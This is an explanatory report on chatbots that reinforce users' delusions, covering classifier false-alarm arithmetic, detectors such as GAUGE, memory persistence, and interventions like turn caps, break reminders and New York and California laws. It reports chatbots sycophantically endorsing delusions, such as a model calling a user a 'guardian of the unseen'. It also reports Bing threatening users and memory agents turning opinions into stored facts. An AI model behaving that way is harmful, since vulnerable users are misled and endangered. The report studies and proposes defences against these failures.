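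Summarising the conversation before each reply lowered the odds of an intervention by 39%, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. Other systems that carry notes forward may have the same problem, depending on what the notes contain. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT receives them only if they are relevant to a serious risk. OpenAI reports that its changes improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

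*Lost in Delusion* used only simulated users, and none believed that someone was persecuting them, so it doesn't cover cases like that of the woman with the noisy neighbour. Its sixteen-turn conversations were also short compared with Allan Brooks's 300 hours with a chatbot.

### Why most alarms are false

Like the forecasts of online arguments, even a good classifier for chatbot conversations raises mostly false alarms, because severe cases are rare. In the random sample of Claude conversations, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of such conversations and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. Among 1.3 million conversations, 1,000 are severe and 1,299,000 aren't. The classifier catches 900 of the severe ones and raises 12,990 false alarms, so about one alarm in 15 is right. In general, if p is the share of severe cases,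 s the share of them that the classifier catches and f the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Because p is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. The table shows results for the same 1.3 million conversations with a stricter classifier and with a second check on everything the first one flags.

| Detector | Severe cases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
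|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 900 | 12,990 | 6.5% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 700 | 1,299 | 35% |
| The first detector, then a second one equally good | 810 | 130 | 86% |

The last row shows why companies check in several stages. It's also too optimistic, because it assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If one classifier misjudges a dark short story, the next often will too, and sometimes so will a human reviewer.

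On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the first detector would raise more than a million alarms a day. If each alarm took five minutes to review, the company would need about 11,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. OpenAI's "small team" can therefore see only cases that have passed a much stricter filter, or a much rarer kind of case.

In the logs of harmed users, the labelling tool marked 133 messages as violent thoughts, and the researchers rejected 51 of them. The tool had wrongly flagged only about one in 3,500 of the roughly 181,000 user messages. Still, 38% of its alarms were false, even among people in serious trouble, who should have violent thoughts more often than others.

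Predicting what someone will do is even harder than classifying what they wrote, so an alarm can be right about a message and still be a poor guide to what happens next. Partnership on AI notes that no assessment of this kind predicts real suicides well.

### Danger without alarming words

Some of the most dangerous exchanges contain no word that a filter would catch. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from Sewell Setzer's conversations with a chatbot character. He asked what would happen if he came home right now, and the character asked him to do so. The exchange is alarming only to someone who knows that he had written about leaving this world to be with her.

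Their detector, GAUGE, looks at the words a model came close to writing as well as those it wrote. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. At each step k of a reply, GAUGE records the log-probabilities of a fixed list of emotional words as a vector r(k), and averages these over the T steps of the reply:

z = (r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)) / T

During calibration, the method builds a reference direction λ from dialogues that people have labelled as safe or harmful. Each harmful example moves λ toward that example's z, scaled to length 1, and each safe one moves λ away. The risk score for a new reply is the cosine of the angle between λ and the reply's z, so it is high when the reply points in a similar direction to the harmful examples. A second score measures how heavily the reply dwells on risky words, even if its direction has barely changed. The calculation adds only 2%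 to 3% to the running time, because the model already produces the probabilities.

GAUGE's results are modest. On a set of dialogues in which the harm mostly depends on context, it scored a harmful dialogue higher than a safe one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 59% for Llama-Guard, a widely used safety classifier. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.64. HateBERT, a detector of abusive language, scored 0.63 even though it ranked the dialogues no better than chance. With severe cases at one in 1,300, a detector of this quality would send reviewers far more false alarms than severe cases.

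GAUGE let through 6% of 299 requests that a chatbot for children should refuse, while Llama-Guard let through 97%. But a detector that blocked everything would let through none, so judging GAUGE also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless requests.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that GAUGE might also score a kind reply, such as "I understand why you feel hopeless", as risky. It would probably make the opposite mistake with Brooks and score his chatbot's enthusiastic replies as low-risk. GAUGE is meant to catch gradual escalation, but the paper tracks changes from word to word within a single reply, so its test can't show whether GAUGE would detect a drift over several hundred messages.

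### Late alarms, and spirals with no alarm

When the woman with the noisy neighbour mentions the hammer and sets off a filter for violence, a good reply is still very valuable if it keeps her from going upstairs. But helping her is harder than it would have been in message 4, because she now believes that the man is monitoring her and can quote the chatbot to support that belief.

Anthropic tested how well a model can change course late in a conversation by having newer models take over real conversations that older Claude models had begun and, in some cases, handled badly. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 replied suitably in 91% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. In conversations with possible sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 16.5%. The smaller Haiku 4.5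 did best at 37%, which Anthropic attributes to training that emphasised pushing back, which it sometimes did more than users liked.

The two tests aren't quite comparable. Anthropic hadn't selected the second set for bad replies, so some of those conversations may have needed no correction. The models are also a year old. Still, the contrast makes sense, because a suicidal message gives the model a clear reason to change course, whereas each compliment in a long series about a theory is much like the one before.

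For most of Brooks's three weeks, a detector for self-harm or violence would have had nothing to flag. OpenAI's work on risk that builds up over time covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and Claude's banner covers suicide and self-harm, so neither is designed for a false belief that hasn't yet led to a threat. A company could add a classifier for delusions, but it would then have to choose when to step in, and the conversation may not have a distinct moment of escalation.

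### The cost of interrupting the wrong person

A needless helpline banner may irritate a novelist for a second, but a needless call to a relative can reveal something the user had told nobody, and a needless police visit can be frightening or worse. It makes sense that OpenAI has a person review the case before it contacts anyone, although the review takes time when an hour may matter.

Refusing to talk can be the worst response. Tech Policy Press points out that a chatbot that rejects every conversation about mental health would abandon people in a crisis. Rein and colleagues found that one model, as its provider served it, accidentally returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations that showed a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that checked only for refusals would have counted each empty reply as a success.

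Someone who mentions a dark thought and gets a stock message with a phone number may also decide not to mention it next time, to the chatbot or to anyone else. Nobody can count how often this happens, because those disclosures are never made. The mildest intervention, a more careful reply in which the chatbot addresses what the person wrote and asks about it, avoids most of this harm. But it also depends most on the model, and on how much of the user's story the model has already accepted.

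## Does breaking up persistence work?

There is much better evidence that breaking up persistence works on the chatbot than on the person. When researchers delete a misleading conversation from a model's context, its answers return to normal, but asking the model to disregard the conversation usually isn't enough. Companies have introduced measures such as break reminders and time limits for users, and legislators have required some of them, apparently without a published test of whether they reduce delusions or self-harm.

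| What the measure interrupts | Examples | Pathways it should weaken | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange | Turn caps, break reminders, time limits, closing a conversation | All four, while the user stays away | No published test of the effect on harm |
| What the chatbot carries forward | Clearing the context, editing memories, prompting the model to change course | Mainly chatbot to self | Quizzes, saved opinions and simulated users |
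| The product | Withdrawing a model, closing role-play to minors | Both pathways that start with the chatbot | Replays of old conversations |

### Caps, breaks and closed conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five turns per conversation and 50 a day. In long conversations, the chatbot had declared its love for one user and threatened others. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model. A user who reached the limit had to start a new conversation with an empty context. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days and to 30 by June.

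The length of the cap matters. At the rate of decay that Mehta and colleagues estimate, a chatbot that endorsed a delusion in every reply would build up more than 90% of its eventual self-influence within ten replies. A five-turn cap would interrupt that process, but a 30-turn cap would take effect long after most of it had happened. The longer cap could still end a harmful conversation. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a comparison of how the two caps affected users.

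Break reminders are milder. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown one during long sessions, and the user can dismiss it. The reminder doesn't change the context, so if the woman with the noisy neighbour carries on, the model still reads the timeline of evidence it wrote. If she goes to bed instead, she stops rehearsing the belief for a few hours and gets some sleep, which could help her even if the chatbot's replies are no better in the morning. Daily time limits for minors work the same way, except that the user can't dismiss them.

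Some chatbots can also end a conversation. Anthropic gave this ability to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in August 2025, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. It was a last resort for persistently abusive users, and Anthropic told the models not to use it when someone might be about to hurt themselves or others. The user could open a new chat at once. A tool with those limits isn't much use against a delusional spiral, because the user is usually friendly and may be in the kind of danger that requires the model to stay.

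### What the law requires after three hours

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. *§ 1702. Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

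The governor's announcement lists this duty under the heading "Interrupt extended use" (Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*). But the statute requires only a message, which doesn't have to suggest stopping. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), a New York lawmaker named Bores argues that the reminder itself interrupts a growing emotional attachment. That is plausible for someone who has half forgotten what they are talking to, but less so for the users in the chat logs who believed they had awakened a conscious machine. They already knew it wasn't human, so the notice doesn't contradict their belief.

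California's SB 243 comes closer to asking people to stop. It requires a notice at least every three hours reminding users that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). This duty covers only users the operator knows are minors, according to a California State Assembly committee document. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but those figures won't show whether the reminders persuaded anyone to take a break.

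California's three-hour gap between break reminders is long for someone in a spiral. Allan Brooks and ChatGPT produced over a million words in about 300 hours, so they would have exchanged roughly 10,000 words between reminders. California's rule also wouldn't have covered Brooks, because he was an adult using a general assistant. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. The draft also required services to let users leave easily, which addresses companion apps that try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

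### Asking a model to forget

A user who realises that a conversation has gone wrong might simply tell the chatbot to ignore everything so far. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether this works with multiple-choice questions. A simulated user argued for a particular wrong answer, more insistently each time, and the model replied in between. Then came an attempt to undo the damage. The measure was how much extra probability the model still gave the wrong answer:

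gap = p(wrong answer after the repair) − p(wrong answer in a clean conversation)

On a set of difficult questions, the smallest model gave the wrong answer an average probability of 9% in a clean conversation and 93% under pressure. When the user then asked it to ignore the pressure and answer factually, the probability fell only to 73%. The same request worked much better with a larger model from the same family on questions about common misconceptions, where it lowered the probability from 93% to 11%, close to the 8% in a clean conversation.

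The experiment tested seven small open models on two sets of 500 questions, giving 14 combinations of model and question set. Shnaidman counted a combination as restored only if it met all five criteria, which included accuracy and confidence close to the clean level.

| Repair | What happens to the history | Combinations restored |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the pressure | Stays | 2 of 14 |
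| User admits the claim was wrong | Stays | 2 of 14 |
| Higher-priority instruction to disregard it | Stays | 2 of 14 |
| Model checks its own answer | Stays | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | Summary replaces it | 11 of 14 |
| Reconstruction of the factual task | Reconstruction replaces it | 12 of 14 |
| Deletion or truncation | Goes | 14 of 14 |

Deleting all the pressure is almost guaranteed to earn a perfect score, because what remains is nearly the same as the clean conversation used for comparison. Partial deletion is more informative. In five combinations with large gaps, the average gap was 0.46 with the full history. It fell to 0.41 when Shnaidman removed the most insistent message, to 0.28 without the two strongest stages of pressure, and to zero only when all the pressure was gone. The length of the conversation didn't cause the gap, since neutral conversations left no such gap.

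Shortening a conversation may therefore fail if it leaves some of the harmful part in place, and it could make things worse. For example, an application that drops the oldest messages first would delete the chatbot's sensible explanation of how footsteps carry through a building but keep its later claim that the man is monitoring her.

Trusted evidence also helped, even with the whole history left in. Average accuracy was 37% with an ordinary request to ignore the pressure, and 93% when the model also received reliable information about the question. But that information came from the answer key, and no equivalent exists for a user's suspicions about her neighbour. An expert's verdict on a mathematical theory might come close.

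Shnaidman's experiment can't separate the user's pressure from the model's wish-like pull toward its own earlier answers, because the history contained both.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) looks only at the chatbot's side of ordinary conversations. The researchers replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary, or kept only the latest exchange. The model's next reply was often as good as it was with the full history, and the model used about an eighth of the context. More than a third of users' follow-up messages made sense without any history. The researchers also found that errors in a model's old replies can spread into its new ones.

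Removing the chatbot's old replies would directly weaken the chatbot-to-self pathway, the largest one in the logs. But if the replies are summarized instead, even a one-sentence summary can preserve an endorsement they contained.

### Memories that outlast the chat

Clearing a conversation does little if the chatbot has saved the belief elsewhere. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested this with personal agents, AI systems that write notes about the user and read them in later chats. In one task, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and described a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as a preference. In a new chat, the user didn't mention the method when asking for a decluttering guide for clients, but the agent still told the clients to catalogue every item.

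Across 16 models, the later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. Agents may tend to save the most persuasive claims, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap was still 28 points between runs of the same task. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact about the user. Newer models relied on the user's claim far less often overall, but saving it still more than doubled the rate.

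Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. These are the results for one of the two agent systems they used:

| Remedy after the agent has written its notes | Later answers that rely on the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% |
| Agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% |

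These reductions look small partly because this model saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs, so most runs had no note to correct. The rate without a saved note was about 30%, so editing removed nearly all of the extra risk. But about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two requests to correct or delete them, which gives users who ask a chatbot to forget something reason to check that it did.

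A retraction helps much more if it comes before the memory system writes its notes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory systems on conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken view. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7% of cases when it could read the old conversation, and in 41.2% when it read notes from a system called Mem0. The notes tended to keep the user's claim and omit the chatbot's correction. When the user accepted the correction during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

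A deluded user often won't accept the correction, so a memory system of this kind could keep the delusion and discard the chatbot's best attempt to challenge it. Bensal and colleagues lowered the rate of sycophancy by including the chatbot's side of the conversation or summarising the history. But their conversations had at most four turns per speaker, and no user was delusional.

### Getting a chatbot to change course

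A chatbot can't retract an endorsement that is no longer in its context. If a company clears the context after the woman has read the timeline, the chatbot's next reply may be sensible, but the chatbot won't explain why it told her something different an hour ago. It would be better for the chatbot to withdraw the claim before the application clears the context. Mehta and colleagues argue that developers should test this kind of recovery separately, because a model that rarely starts endorsing a delusion may still be bad at stopping.

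Aquilina and colleagues come closest to testing whether breaking up persistence works. They tried seven changes on the four models that had done badly. The table gives the results for deluded users, scored from 0 (the reply didn't confirm the delusion) to 2 (the worst).

| Step before each reply | Average confirmation of the delusion | Replies pointing to help in the last four turns |
|---|---|---|
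| None | 0.88 | 36% |
| Summarise the conversation | 0.94 | 28% |
| Write advice for the reply | 0.88 | 34% |
| Assess distress | 0.83 | 38% |
| Assess distress and write advice | 0.75 | 43% |
| Follow standing safety instructions | 0.75 | 40% |
| Assess delusion | 0.66 | 39% |
| Assess delusion and write advice | 0.60 | 45% |

The best method cut confirmation by about a third. In one conversation, a user said she would take her mother out of a care facility because the staff were poisoning her. Qwen3-30B called the user a "guardian of the unseen" when it replied directly. When it first assessed the delusion and wrote itself advice, it urged her to talk to a mental health professional before doing anything irreversible.

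The method also made replies colder. They less often validated and more often dismissed the deluded users' emotions. Llama-3.1-8B treated a worried daughter's interest in sage and lavender oil as a spiritual delusion and began questioning her about it.

Summaries made matters slightly worse in these simulations but worked well in Shnaidman's experiment. This is probably because Shnaidman's summary replaced the history and left out the user's advocacy, while the summary here was added to the full history.

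*AI Psychosis* reports a stronger effect from a simpler method. Before each reply, the model received a score between 0 and 1 for how much the user's latest message resembled posts from Reddit communities about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences. In 34-turn conversations with GPT-5, the simulated users' scores rose by an average of 0.021 per turn when the model didn't receive the score and fell by 0.019 when it did. Results were similar for two smaller models. But the score measures only the user's language, so a chatbot could lower it by changing the subject, even though a real user might keep the belief.

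Neither study tested a cap, a break or a cleared context, and in both the simulated user reacted to the chatbot's new replies. The improvement therefore reflects both better replies and the easier conversation that followed from them. Real users may be harder to steer. When Anthropic tested its models on real conversations, they corrected course in only a minority of those that were possibly sycophantic.

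### Withdrawing a model or a feature

A company can also replace the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, brought it back for paying users within days, after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The replays by Moore and colleagues suggest that replacing the model can help even users who keep their old conversations. No published study seems to compare users' health before and after the withdrawal.

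Character.AI went further with minors, closing open-ended chat to users under 18 in late 2025 after first limiting them to two hours a day. As long as a teenager stays away, the ban stops the chatbot from influencing either the teenager or itself. The ban depends on the company knowing who is under 18, and the company doesn't appear to have published results. The New York State Senate has considered a similar bill, which would bar AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

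### Ways around the limits

Users can get around nearly all of these measures by opening a new chat, pasting in the old persona or moving to another service. The participant who carried a ritual message from one conversation to the next would have bypassed a turn cap in seconds.

The limits can still help despite such workarounds. A pasted message usually brings back much less than several hundred old replies would, and someone who has to rebuild the story each time has more chances to stop. Moving to another service can also help, as it did when Brooks took his theory to Gemini. The limits should work best on people who are still unsure, and least well on those who believe a conscious friend is waiting to be restored.

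Those users are also the most likely to be hurt by an abrupt cut-off, and the psychiatric literature on folie à deux contains a similar warning about separation. A company could reduce the shock by announcing the change in advance, tapering use and helping the person contact someone they trust. No trial has compared gradual and sudden endings for attached chatbot users.

Some evidence suggests that users would lose less than they expect if persistence were broken up. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which people talked to AI that either sought or avoided a relationship with them. The relationship-seeking AI improved participants' mood during sessions, but this benefit shrank over 20 sessions, and there was no lasting gain in well-being. These results are averages across participants and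 don't show what happens to a lonely person who suddenly loses a companion.

### Most long conversations are harmless

People have long conversations with chatbots to write novels, fix software and study for exams. If long conversations were ten times as likely as the average Claude conversation to have severe potential for distorting reality, only about one in 130 would have it. A cap on length would therefore interrupt about 129 other conversations for each severe one.

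Heavy companionship use is more concerning than length alone. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they were heavier users, though unhappy people may be more likely to seek out companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but that can't fully replace the missing answers.

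Some measures disrupt harmless users much more than others. A novelist can dismiss a break reminder in a second and may never notice that the application has condensed the chatbot's old replies. But she could lose an afternoon if the application closes the conversation in the middle of a chapter.
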